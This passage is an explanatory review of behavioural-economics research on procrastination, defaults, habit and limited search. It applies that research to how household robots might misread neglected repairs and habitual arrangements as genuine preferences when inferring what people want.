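O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people can put off important jobs while getting on with trivial ones when there is more than one way to do a job. Suppose Bob, still with b = 0.7 and δ = 10/11, could wrap the tap in tape at a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 5. Taping is worth 3 to him if he does it today and 2.9 if he leaves it until tomorrow, so he does it at once. Now suppose he learns of a thorough repair that costs 6 and brings 16. It is worth 5.2 today, more than the tape, but 6.4 if he leaves it until tomorrow. A naive Bob drops the tape, keeps planning the thorough repair for the next day, and never does either.

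Bob picks the job by its long-run benefit, but whether he ever starts it depends on how the immediate effort compares with what he would lose by a short delay. Better options tend to be more ambitious and take more effort on the day, which makes them easier to postpone. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of retirement saving, which many people never plan carefully despite its importance, or perhaps because of it. We may therefore learn least from the state of Bob's kitchen about the improvements he most wants to make.

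O'Donoghue and Rabin describe endless delay as an artefact of their simple model. In practice a deadline often ends the delay, though it may still be expensive. Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* gives the example of a library fine that costs $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after. With b = 0.5, next week's $15 feels like $7.50, so a naive borrower waits. A week later, the $25 due in another week feels like $12.50, which is less than the $15 due now, so the borrower waits again and pays $25. A sophisticated borrower foresees this, compares $10 now with $25 later, and pays the $10.

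Bob might also stop delaying if he noticed after a month that he never keeps to his plans. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, ask why so many people don't seem to notice. In their model, a person has to set aside time to reflect on past behaviour, and can put that off like any other chore. With the simple discount b, people can keep putting it off if reflecting takes some effort. Under more general forms of discounting, in which a person's future selves also disagree with each other, they can keep putting it off even if it takes no effort. Christensen and Murooka also distinguish procrastination, where someone does less than they planned, from planned delay. The dripping tap is compatible with both, because it carries no record of Bob's plans.

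### How strong present bias is

Estimates of b depend on what people are waiting for. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated b at 0.938 for money after correcting for selective reporting (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), and at 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume, so a household chore probably has a b between the two averages. An earlier study, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), covered 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same experimental method. It also found present bias on average, with large differences between studies and modest over-reporting of the bias.

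In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, even a mild present bias, such as b = 0.938, can leave a dripping tap unrepaired. If ordinary discounting is slight, a fully naive person postpones a job whenever the benefit of finishing it a day sooner is less than c(1 − b)/b, where c is the cost of doing the job. For a six-hour job, that threshold is two hours a day at b = 0.75 and about 24 minutes a day at b = 0.938. A naive person with the milder bias would therefore keep postponing a six-hour job that saves 20 minutes a day, even though the time saved would equal the time spent after 18 days.

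This calculation assumes that Bob is completely naive about his own future behaviour. The two meta-analyses estimate how strongly people discount the future, not how well they predict their own behaviour. If Bob knows himself fairly well, the same b may delay him by only a few days.

### Inertia and factory settings

Bob may also leave something as it is without ever having planned to change it. In the simplest model of this, a person switches from the current arrangement only if

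U(alternative) − U(current) > cost of switching

Egebark and Ekström (2013), in *Can Indifference Make the World Greener?*, tested the rule at a large Swedish university where many printers printed on one side of the paper unless the user changed the setting. They switched the default to double-sided on 25 printers in 18 departments, on randomly chosen dates. Changing the setting took a few seconds under either default. Each print job is also a separate decision, with no future benefit to weigh against present effort, so present bias shouldn't matter.

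On the day the printers' default switched to double-sided, the number of sheets per printed page fell from about 0.85 to 0.73, where 1 would mean that people printed everything single-sided and 0.5 that they printed everything double-sided. Paper use fell by 15%, or about 30 sheets per printer per day, while the number of pages stayed the same. Egebark and Ekström conclude that the default determines how people print roughly a third of all documents. The effect had not faded when they checked more than six months later. An earlier e-mail from the university's environmental coordinator, asking staff in some departments to print double-sided, had made no measurable difference.

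Egebark and Ekström think that most of the people who kept the default were close to indifferent. Detailed records from two of the switched printers support this. Double-sided printing almost doubled for the shortest documents but didn't change for documents of more than 40 pages, where the choice matters more. If this is right, these users lost almost nothing by keeping the default, and it would be harsh to call that a failing. Egebark and Ekström can't rule out that people grow to like whichever setting is current, or that they prefer to print as everyone else does.

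When Egebark and Ekström asked 19 department heads for permission to change the printers' default from single-sided to double-sided, 18 agreed. This suggests that the departments had kept the setting the printers came with. A typical department would save only about $60 a year by switching, so nobody had much reason to look into it. The single-sided default affected thousands of printouts, though nobody at the university had clearly chosen it.

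The experiment also shows that merely observing existing arrangements can mislead. Some of the university's printers already had a double-sided default, and their users printed double-sided more often than users of the experimental printers did after the switch. Presumably more of them liked double-sided printing to begin with. Comparing the two kinds of printer without an experiment would have overestimated the effect of the default by 50%.

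In *The effectiveness of a green default nudge in achieving resource conservation*, González-Ramírez (2024) followed 1,512 students at a private college in New York for two semesters before and two semesters after the college made double-sided printing the default in 2019. Sheets per student fell by 14%, close to the Swedish result. The college changed every computer at once, so there was no control group. It also added a pop-up window with environmental information, which may have contributed to the drop, although most students later reported that they had come to skip it.

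Before the default changed, the average student printed about 150 single-sided and 130 double-sided pages a semester, which looks like a mild preference for single-sided printing. In a 2022 survey of 827 students, 59% said they preferred a double-sided default and 24% preferred a single-sided one. These were mostly different students, and they had lived with the new default, so their answers may partly reflect what they were used to. Still, printing habits under the old default were a poor guide to which default later students said they wanted.

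### Thermostats

A thermostat is closer to what a household robot might find, because it stays where the last person left it. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, changed the default settings in an OECD office building over six weeks of the heating season. When they lowered the default by 1°C, the temperature that employees chose fell by 0.38°C on average. They attribute 65% of this drop to the occupants' behaviour.

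People leave a default temperature alone only while they find it tolerable. Lowering the default by 1°C reduced the chosen temperatures more than lowering it by 2°C did, presumably because the colder office made people uncomfortable enough to change the setting. The default had less effect on employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment.

*Nudgeable, to a Degree*, a master's thesis by Nelson-Poteet (2025), describes a similar experiment in 566 student rooms at the University of Delaware. Over four weeks, the university remotely lowered the default thermostat setting in four groups of rooms by up to 3°F, either gradually or at once, and reset any thermostats that students had changed two or five times a week. In the last week, when the default was 3°F below normal in all four groups, the average settings were within 0.2°F of it. In the control group, which started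 at the normal setting, students had turned their thermostats down by an average of 1.7°F on their own. Many of them evidently liked a cooler room, so the effect of the default was smaller than it first appears. Students in 188 rooms made no adjustment during the experiment.

Nelson-Poteet then surveyed the students, and 235 answered. Most, 82%, said they would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier, which fits a model with switching costs. But 24% had not known how to adjust it, and 28% believed that their thermostat didn't work properly, though inspections found no evidence of a broken one. Missing or false information constrained these students' ability to adjust the temperature, so it would be misleading to describe them as weighing comfort against the effort of doing so.

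The survey also gave Nelson-Poteet a rough test of inattention. If students had forgotten about their thermostats, a questionnaire about them should have prompted many students to change the setting. Occupants changed it in only 43 of 156 rooms during the remaining days of data collection, after an average of nearly two days. But students who were already comfortable had no reason to change the setting, so the result is only weak evidence against inattention.

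### When the stakes don't seem to matter

The switching-cost model predicts that people will act once they have enough to lose. One of the best measured tests of this comes from Medicare Part D, the American public insurance programme for prescription drugs, which randomly assigns a default plan to low-income members who don't choose one. *Who Makes an Active Choice?* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 16% chose a plan when they first qualified. Five years later, only a third of those with an assigned plan had switched out of it by choice.

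Brot-Goldberg and colleagues tested whether these people stayed in their plans because they had adapted to them. They looked at members whose default changed from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to their needs. Members who had adapted to the old plan should have made the effort to keep it, but 92% moved to the new default. A later version of the study put the figure at 96%.

*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) shows that plan members were hardly more likely to choose for themselves when the default suited them badly, even when following it would substantially reduce the amount of medication they took. Weak preferences can't explain this, though they may explain Egebark and Ekström's printing results, where users chose for themselves once a document was long enough. Higher stakes should make people more willing to switch if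 they have compared plans and decided that switching isn't worth the trouble, but not if they never look at the plans.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that temporary shocks to attention account for two-thirds of the variation in who makes an active choice. Most of the difference between choosers and non-choosers is therefore temporary, and the same person may choose one year and do nothing the next. Similarly, Bob might pick up the shirt on the day his mother announces a visit, without caring any more about tidiness that week.

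The rate of inattention may be well above the rate at home in Medicare, because an insurance plan is complicated and out of sight, whereas Bob has to step over the shirt. But people can get used to something they see every day, as they do when an arrangement becomes a habit.

### Draughty houses and hidden costs

An economist might suspect that much of this apparent neglect makes sense. Fixing the tap may mean a wet cupboard and an afternoon spent waiting for a plumber, and an outsider who values the repair at 4 may not have counted either. A family may also want the repair but be unable to afford it. Repairs that somebody else pays for are a good place to look for these hidden inconveniences.

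Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015) studied such an offer in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?* The American government's Weatherization Assistance Program improves low-income families' homes at no charge, with work such as insulation, new windows and a new furnace. The average home in the study received improvements worth more than $5,000, and Fowlie and colleagues estimate the energy savings at between $1,500 and just over $3,600 in present value. They identified more than 30,000 Michigan households that probably qualified and randomly assigned about a quarter of them to an encouragement campaign, leaving the rest alone.

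The campaign included almost 7,000 initial home visits, 23,500 automated calls, and more than 15,000 door hangers and postcards. Staff spoke in person with nearly two-thirds of the encouraged households. In a second phase, they made about 9,000 phone calls and 2,700 visits to help people complete and deliver the paperwork, which included utility bills, proof of earnings and the deeds to the house. The whole campaign cost around $450,000, or more than $1,000 for each home that received the work.

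| | Left alone | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2% | 15% |
| Received the improvements | under 1% | almost 6% |

The campaign raised applications sevenfold, which means that some households would have liked the improvements but didn't know about them or were put off by the forms. Yet 85% of the encouraged households didn't apply, even though the work was free and worth thousands of dollars.

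Fowlie and colleagues suggest that the remaining effort and disruption may have outweighed the benefits for most of these households. Even with help, a family had to deal with staff, meet contractors and put up with a construction crew in the house. If these burdens are large, what people do is closer to what is good for them than it looks. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't measure the burdens separately. The results would look the same if a family had meant to apply but kept putting it off, or had thrown the postcard away unread.

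The improvements may also be worth less than experts promise. Chicago Policy Review's *Beyond the Rebound Effect* (2020) describes later work by the same economists on whether energy efficiency saves less money in practice than engineering models predict. In their Michigan data, the savings appeared to be well below the cost of the work. That is a good reason for a family not to spend $5,000 of its own on insulation, but a weaker reason to turn down the same insulation for free, since even the low estimate leaves the family $1,500 better off before accounting for the hassle.

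The hassle didn't affect everyone equally. Fowlie and colleagues compared the 178 households that received the work without encouragement with 435 that received it after being encouraged. The encouraged households had higher incomes, averaging $19,783 against $17,048, and stood to save less energy. On those measures, the paperwork seems to have screened out families with less to gain. But the encouraged households were also more likely to include an elderly person (38% against 28%) or children (27% against 19%). The programme gives priority to both groups, so the paperwork may have kept away some of the households it most wanted to reach.

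We can't tell from a dripping tap alone why its owner hasn't fixed it. A naive Bob with b = 0.5 leaves his dripping. A neighbour with no present bias might leave hers dripping too, because the pipe runs behind a tiled wall and the repair would cost her 11 for a benefit of 10. Another neighbour would spend 6 on the repair but has only 4. These owners would respond differently to offers of help. A loan of 2 would be enough for the neighbour who is short of money, but it wouldn't change the mind of the one with the tiled wall, because the repair would still cost her more than it is worth. Bob would happily book a plumber for next week but might well cancel on the morning of the visit.

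The Michigan results include a real example of this. Of every 100 encouraged households, about 85 never applied, fewer than six received the improvements, and the remaining nine or so applied but didn't receive them. Some of the nine may not have qualified, and others may still have been waiting, because the programme ranks applicants by need. All of them had asked for the work, but their houses were as draughty as those of the households that never applied.

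## Habit and limited search in everyday arrangements

Apart from problems people neglect, such as draughts and dripping taps, much of the state of a home comes from habit. Suppose Bob keeps his scissors in a drawer by the front door because he used to open parcels in the hall. He now opens them in the kitchen, but out of habit he still walks to the hall to fetch the scissors and put them back. A robot that treats effort as a sign of preference would mistakenly conclude that he wants the scissors kept in the hall.

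Psychologists would call that walk a habit. Bob may also have picked a drawer that had room, without ever looking for the best one.

### When a cue replaces a decision

*Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) defines a habit as a disposition to respond in a particular way, which the surroundings trigger automatically because the person has responded that way in them before. *A New Look at Habits and the Interface Between Habits and Goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) adds that the cue can be a place, a familiar person or the act that usually precedes the habit. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who, perhaps thinking about research, heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovation. Similar cues can trigger the same habit. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (Wood, Labrecque and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who always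 adds sugar to their coffee and does so with other cups as well as their own.

People usually form a habit while pursuing some goal, but the reward matters much less once the habit exists. The drawer where Bob keeps his scissors is therefore better evidence of what suited him when he started using it than of what suits him now. His habit also maintains the conditions it depends on. He can reach for the scissors without thinking only because he always returns them to the same drawer, which he also does without thinking.

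### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested whether a habit persists when people dislike the result. They gave 98 filmgoers at a campus cinema boxes of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. The participants watched 15 minutes of trailers, then rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate it at the cinema. Another 60 people did the same in a campus meeting room, with music videos instead of trailers. The researchers weighed each box before and after.

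A second experiment, with 89 people, took place entirely in the cinema. Each popcorn box had a handle that kept one hand occupied, so people had to eat with the left hand in half the sessions and with the right in the other half. The table gives the drop in consumption when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points of the box. A negative number means people ate more stale popcorn than fresh.

| Cinema popcorn habit | Cinema | Meeting room | Cinema, usual hand | Cinema, other hand |
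|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 | −9 | 13 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. In the meeting room they ate much less of it than of the fresh popcorn, but in the cinema the difference was not statistically significant. Eating with their non-dominant hand seems to have interrupted the automatic movement, so taste again affected how much they ate. Anyone who collected the boxes from the cinema might have concluded that its regular popcorn eaters didn't care whether popcorn was fresh.

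Neal and colleagues describe the strong-habit group in the cinema as eating equal amounts of fresh and stale popcorn, but the data can't establish this. With a standard error of about 7 points, the true drop in the first experiment could have been anything from nothing to more than 20 points. When the researchers controlled for how much each person liked the popcorn, the overall pattern was no longer statistically significant in either experiment.

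People with strong habits can still act on other motives. *Do habits always override intentions?* measured how often people ate 21 kinds of snack over two weeks. Those with stronger snacking habits ate more, those who intended to avoid snacks ate less, and the study found no sign that intentions mattered less to people with strong habits. But a habit can outlast the decision to drop it. The 2026 trial *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* tracked people who were trying to lose a snacking habit. Among the 66 whose habits had almost finished weakening, reaching that point took 22 days on average and as long as 79.

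### How much of a day is habitual

In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students at a Texas university watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers counted an act as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. In a one-day study of 70 students, who could list only one act at a time, 35% of acts met this definition, compared with 43% in a two-day study of 209 students, who could list everything they were doing. Washing, dressing, going to bed and getting up were among the most habitual activities.

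Frequency and place alone can't distinguish a habit from a decision that someone makes afresh each day with the same result. The students' thoughts help tell the two apart. During habitual acts, their minds were on something else 60% of the time in the smaller study and 51% in the larger one, compared with 29% and 36% during other acts.

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. They asked separately whether habit had started the current act and whether it was helping to carry it out. For example, Bob might deliberately decide to cut some string, then walk to the hall drawer without thinking. Habit had started 65% of the acts and was helping to carry out 88%. The second figure is probably more relevant to where people store things, because they mostly fetch and return things while doing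 something else.

These percentages are higher than those from the Texas diaries, but the studies measured different things. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* describes a continuing disagreement over whether to define habits by frequency, consistency or how automatic they are. It defines them by how regularly people do something when they have the chance, so going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the light when leaving a room.

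Rebar and colleagues also found that 76% of acts matched what people intended. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46% of acts both matched an intention and began out of habit. By subtraction, 19% began out of habit without matching an intention, about three in ten of the acts that began out of habit. A robot that assumed people intend their habitual acts would therefore usually be right.

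It could still be wrong about the arrangement. When Bob fetches the scissors from the hall, he intends to fetch them, so his act would count as matching his intention, but he has no particular intention about where the scissors should be.

### The first cupboard that will do

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to theories in which people compare every option and choose the best. He wrote that there was no evidence that people do the necessary calculations in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one. Someone selling a house might regard any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, it makes sense to accept the first one above that price.

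This way of choosing is now called satisficing, and the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory options is called the aspiration level. In his 1953 draft of the paper, Simon adds that the level tends to rise when people easily find good options and fall when they don't.

Suppose Bob has just moved in and needs somewhere to keep his mugs. The cupboard by the door is worth 6 to him, the one over the sink 7 and the one above the kettle 9. His aspiration level is 5, so he will take the first cupboard he opens that is worth at least that much. He opens the one by the door first and puts the mugs there. If he had started at the kettle, he would have put them in the best cupboard. The same preferences can therefore lead to different arrangements, depending on where Bob starts. Simon acknowledges in his draft that this makes some choices very hard to predict, because no theory gives the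 order in which people examine their options.

The position of the mugs shows only that the cupboard by the door is worth at least 5 to Bob. A robot that assumes he compared all three cupboards would wrongly infer that he prefers it to the other two. Bob may choose tools and routes the same way, using the first knife that will cut a tomato or the first route that gets him to work on time. Once he has repeated these choices for a few weeks, they may become habits, and then nothing prompts him to look at the alternatives.

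Stopping early is sometimes the best policy. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, use a rule from economic theory for deciding when to stop. In its simplest form, a person should keep trying new options until

c = ∫ (x − z) dF(x)

Here, c is the time and bother of trying one more option, z is the value of the best option so far, and x is the unknown value of the next one, which follows the distribution F. The integral covers only values of x above z, because a person who finds something worse can go back. If Bob thinks the next cupboard is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, it has a 40% chance of beating his 6, and would beat it by 2 on average when it did. The expected gain is 0.8, so he should stop if the time and bother of looking further outweigh that. A robot that knew this might still move the mugs, since Bob would be spared the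 time and bother if the robot did the searching.

### The commuters who didn't go back

It is hard to tell from somebody's usual choice whether they stopped searching at a sensible point. Larcom and colleagues were able to study this when a strike disrupted the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014. The strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time, so many commuters had to try another route.

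The researchers used travel-card records for 18,113 people who travelled on every normal working morning over four weeks and on at least one morning of the strike. They compared people who changed their usual journey during the strike with people who didn't. Before the strike, these commuters made their usual journey on about 84% of mornings. After the strike, that share fell by 5.7 percentage points more among those who had changed their journey than among those who hadn't.

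Larcom and colleagues estimated how many people had switched by studying 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. A week after the stations reopened, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had deviated during the strike than among those who had not. Other ways of defining who was disrupted gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points, but those definitions probably put many disrupted people in the comparison group. The records end that week, so they can't show how many people kept their new routes permanently.

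Disrupted commuters saved about 20 seconds more per trip than the others, on a journey that averaged 32 minutes. That saving is averaged over all disrupted commuters, including those who went back to their old route. If the one in 20 who switched account for the whole gain, they saved more than six minutes each. They could have found these routes before the strike, but the Underground map makes that difficult because it distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to ride between them. Commuters in areas where the map is more distorted were more likely to switch after the strike, which suggests that many had kept to their old route because they didn't know of a better one.

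Larcom and colleagues then asked whether these people had been sensible to stop searching. They estimated that saving 40 seconds a day for four years is worth about £380. By the stopping rule, not trying an unfamiliar route is justified only if trying it for one day would cost the commuter more than £380. They found this implausible and concluded that commuters experiment too little. Present bias doesn't change the conclusion, since with a factor b of 0.7 the threshold is still about £270.

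The £380 figure depends on a generous estimate of how much people dislike commuting. Forty seconds per working day adds up to less than 12 hours over four years, so commuters would have to value their time at more than £30 an hour to reach that figure. At £10 an hour, it drops to a little over £100. That still seems a lot for one morning's trial, although someone who might lose a job by arriving late might not think so. In the 2017 journal version, Larcom and colleagues conclude that search costs "alone are unlikely" to explain the behaviour.

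Most disrupted commuters returned to their old routes, which were probably better for many of them. Others may have gone back out of habit, or because crowding during the disruption made the alternative seem worse than it normally is. The study therefore shows that some settled routines are mistakes, but not that the others were the best available.

### Reasons people give for where they put things

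Object arrangements are harder to test because no strike forces people to try a different kitchen layout. Fashae and colleagues relied instead on what their 63 participants reported about their own choices. They considered four reasons for those choices, which they call spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. Each participant completed four tasks, two starting from scratch and two from an existing arrangement. After each task, participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 and their agreement with 12 statements, three for each reason.

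The answers fell into four groups that broadly matched the four reasons and accounted for 61% of the variation. But the groups overlapped. One statement about habitual convenience was also closely associated with spatial practicality, perhaps because keeping mugs near the kettle suits both people's routines and the layout of the room. People rated spatial practicality and habitual convenience as the most important reasons. The table shows how much the odds of reporting higher satisfaction rose when a person's score for each reason was one standard deviation higher.

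| Reason | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic coherence: related items go together | 3.10 | 1.49 to 6.45 |
| Spatial practicality: items fit the space | 3.01 | 1.67 to 5.44 |
| Habitual convenience: often-used items are easy to reach | 1.90 | 1.17 to 3.09 |
| Commonsense appropriateness: items are where others expect them | 1.62 | 0.91 to 2.90 |

"Habitual convenience" describes a deliberate choice about a routine, not habit in the psychologists' sense. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I considered how often I use each item". They had also never used these virtual kitchens, so the rooms had no familiar cues to trigger a habitual response. If Bob took part, he would probably put the scissors in the kitchen and give convenience as his reason, even though he keeps his own in the hall.

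Any two participants put only about five of ten objects in the same places in the kitchen, and fewer than four in the living room. Fashae and colleagues built a planner that arranges objects according to the weight a person gives to each reason. For the four participants used as examples, it put 40% to 90% of objects where the person had. Because people disagree this much, a robot can't rely on a general idea of tidiness and has good reason to learn from each household's existing arrangement, even if some of it is left over from old routines.

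### When a habit is worth keeping

Not every habitual arrangement is an error that needs correcting. Students in the Texas diary studies reported that habitual acts took less attention and were less stressful than other acts. These are correlations, and habitual acts may simply be easier, but people plausibly benefit from not having to think about where the scissors are. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, describes habits as an important way people achieve long-term goals, and calls it outdated to see habits and goals as opposed. *Underestimating Habits*, a student thesis, cites research that links routines to feelings of safety and of meaning in life.

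A change also makes an arrangement less useful while people are getting used to it. Suppose a robot moves Bob's mugs from the cupboard by the door, worth 6 a day, to the one over the sink, which will be worth 7 once he is used to it. Until then, he keeps opening the wrong cupboard and gets only 4 a day. If that lasts 22 days, the average for the snacking habits, he loses 44 in total. He then gains 1 a day, so making up the loss takes another 44 days. If he is moving out in two months, he should leave the mugs by the door, even though he wouldn't choose that cupboard if he were starting again. The cupboard above the kettle is worth 9 a day, so if the mugs went there instead, he would make up the loss about 15 days after getting used to it.

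Rearranging a shared kitchen is more disruptive, because everyone has to adjust. If Bob moves the mugs and his flatmate keeps returning them to the old cupboard, neither of them will know where to look. Leaving the mugs in an awkward place can therefore be better than moving them somewhere more convenient if only Bob would know the new place.

Keeping things in a stable place saves thought and helps people coordinate, but these benefits don't favour one place over another. Once everyone has adjusted, mugs above the kettle are just as easy to find without thinking, and they are closer to hand. The benefits of stability count against changes that are frequent, unannounced or only a small improvement, but they don't justify keeping a bad arrangement for ever.

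Familiarity can be different, because a person may value the particular arrangement itself. Bob might keep a teapot on an inconvenient shelf because his grandmother kept hers there. If he likes seeing it there, moving it to a more convenient shelf would be a loss to him even after he got used to the change.

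## How neglect and habit are misread as preferences

A robot that assumes Bob acts almost optimally would be right about his teapot but wrong about his scissors. The assumption is more harmful when something is broken, because the robot would treat each day without a repair as more evidence that nobody wants one.

### A tap that leaks for 30 days

The following example uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic short. A tap in Alice's kitchen has leaked for 30 days. The robot starts with even odds on whether she wants it fixed, and assumes that on each day she repairs it with probability

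P(repair) = 1/(1 + exp(−v))

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two actions. The variable v is how much better repairing the tap is for Alice than leaving it alone, multiplied by β. Suppose v is 2 if she wants the tap fixed and −2 if she doesn't.

If she wants it fixed, she repairs it on any given day with probability 0.881 and leaves it with probability 0.119. If she doesn't, she leaves it with probability 0.881. A day without a repair is therefore about 7.4 times (exactly exp(2)) as likely if she doesn't want it fixed.

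A repaired tap stops leaking, so if a tap still leaks after 30 days, Alice must have left it alone every day. As with Bob's shirt, the robot multiplies the daily ratios together. It gets exp(60), which leaves it at odds of about 10²⁶ to 1 that Alice does not want her tap fixed.

Suppose Alice thinks of the tap on only 2% of days. On the other 98%, she leaves it alone whether or not she wants it fixed. On any given day, the chance that she leaves it alone is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.119 = 0.982 if she wants it fixed, and 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.881 = 0.998 if she doesn't. The daily ratio falls to about 1.0155, which compounds to only 1.6 after 30 days.

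| How often Alice thinks of the tap | Chance of leaving it for a day if she wants it fixed | Chance if she doesn't | Odds after 30 days that she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.119 | 0.881 | about 10²⁶ to 1 |
| On 2% of days | 0.982 | 0.998 | about 1.6 to 1 |

Under the first model, the log odds that Alice doesn't want the tap fixed rise by 2 every day the leak lasts. Day 30 counts as much as day 1, although by then Alice is more likely to have stopped noticing the drip. Even if the robot started out a million to one that Alice wants the tap fixed, since nearly everyone would, after a week of leaking it would think it more likely that she doesn't. Shah and colleagues found that overestimating how long a person had been acting made apples look unwanted. Here the robot has the number of days right, and the error comes from its model of Alice.

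Under the 2% model, the odds take about 150 days to reach 10 to 1. Even that may be too fast, because under it, Alice has a new chance of noticing the tap each day. If she has stopped noticing it altogether, the later days provide no evidence of what she wants.

The length of the leak suggests that the first model is wrong. Under that model, Alice would have only a 2% chance of leaving the tap for 30 days in a row even if she didn't want it fixed, since 0.881³⁰ is about 0.022. If she rarely thinks of it, the chance is 59% or 93%, depending on what she wants. But the robot's odds only compare two explanations with each other, so the robot can't tell from them when both are poor. And if the robot can adjust v, it can improve the fit without questioning the model. At v = −6, an attentive Alice would have a 93% chance of leaving the tap for 30 days, so the robot would conclude that she strongly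 opposes a repair.

### Leaks in real homes

Smart water meters give some idea of how often real leaks go unnoticed. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *Smart Practices to Save Water* (2023) draws on hourly readings from four American utilities. Sacramento counted a leak when a house used at least five gallons every hour for five days. Before the city started sending leak notices, the average leak in a single-family house lasted 713 hours, or just under 30 days. A few very long leaks pull that average up. The median was 10 days, over a period that includes the notices.

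San Francisco's utility surveys customers a week after a leak stops. Of the 2,138 who answered, 77% had not known about the continuous water use until they got the notice. More than half blamed a leaky toilet, which is easier to miss than a dripping tap. The survey leaves out people whose leaks never stopped, some of whom may have known and not minded. Still, a household that doesn't know about a leak will leave it alone whatever its preferences, so a robot can learn nothing about those preferences from the 30 days.

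If inattention explains many leaks, telling people about their leaks should reduce the water lost. In three of the four utilities' programmes for single-family houses, the average volume lost to leaks fell by 29% to 50% after the notices began. In the fourth, where staff sent postcards only twice a month, it rose by 13%. None of the programmes had a control group, so a drought or the pandemic may account for some of the change.

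*Home water-use app improves water conservation* (Danelski, 2025) describes a study of about 3,600 households in Folsom, California, that volunteered to use an app. On the day after the app sent a leak alert, water use dropped by roughly half. An alert doesn't change the price of a plumber or how much a family dislikes waste, so the quick response suggests that many of these families would have wanted to stop the leak earlier. However, the reduction shrank to 30% on the second day and 9% by the sixth. A repair should lower water use permanently, so some households may have just turned something off for a day.

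### A task finished on the last day

Alice may also know about a task, care about it and still put it off. In a simulation by the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day's delay. She waits until the ninth day. An algorithm estimates R from what she does each day.

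Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of human behavior. In the first, Alice acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which she is most impatient about the nearest delays. After Alice had waited six days, the algorithm using the first model was very confident that she didn't care enough about the paper to write it. With the second model, it never became confident of this.

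When Alice did the work, the first model's estimate of R rose only to slightly above where it had started. A perfectly optimal person would do the task on the first day or never, so a late finish fit the model only if Alice's choices were mostly noise. The model therefore treated the nine days as nearly uninformative, even though finishing the paper showed that she cared about it. A leaking tap has no deadline, so its owner may never fix it and correct the estimate even that much.

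### What different causes leave behind

The table lists several causes with an example of each. The third column applies if the robot models the human as near-optimal, and the fourth applies if the robot acts only on the inferred reward.

| Cause | Trace | Inferred reward | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | A tap that has leaked for a month | Alice prefers the leak to a repair | Leaves it leaking |
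| Present bias | A bicycle that has had a flat tyre for a year | Riding it is worth less to Bob than the trouble of mending it | Gives the bicycle away |
| Habit | Scissors in a drawer far from where Bob opens parcels | Bob wants them in that drawer | Takes them back there after every use |
| Default | A flat that came without a carbon monoxide alarm and still has none | The tenant doesn't think an alarm is worth buying | Never suggests one |
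| Constraint | A draughty house whose owner can't afford insulation | The owner doesn't mind draughts | Ignores an offer of free insulation |
| Unfinished project | Packed boxes in the hall on the day before a move | Alice likes having boxes in the hall | Carries them back in from the van |
| Natural change missing from the dynamics | Dust on a vase | Alice wants the vase dusty | Protects the dust |

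Steinhardt and Evans point out that if an algorithm wrongly treats an action as available to a person, it may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it. For example, it could infer that a tenant whose lease forbids drilling likes bare walls. An algorithm can make a similar mistake about what a person knows. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, and an algorithm that assumes the person knew infers that they like walking.

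RLSP misreads the moving boxes because it ignores everything after the robot arrives. Checking the robot's predictions would not expose the mistake quickly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. Until the van comes, a robot that has inferred that Alice likes boxes will also be correct when it predicts that they will still be in the hall tomorrow.

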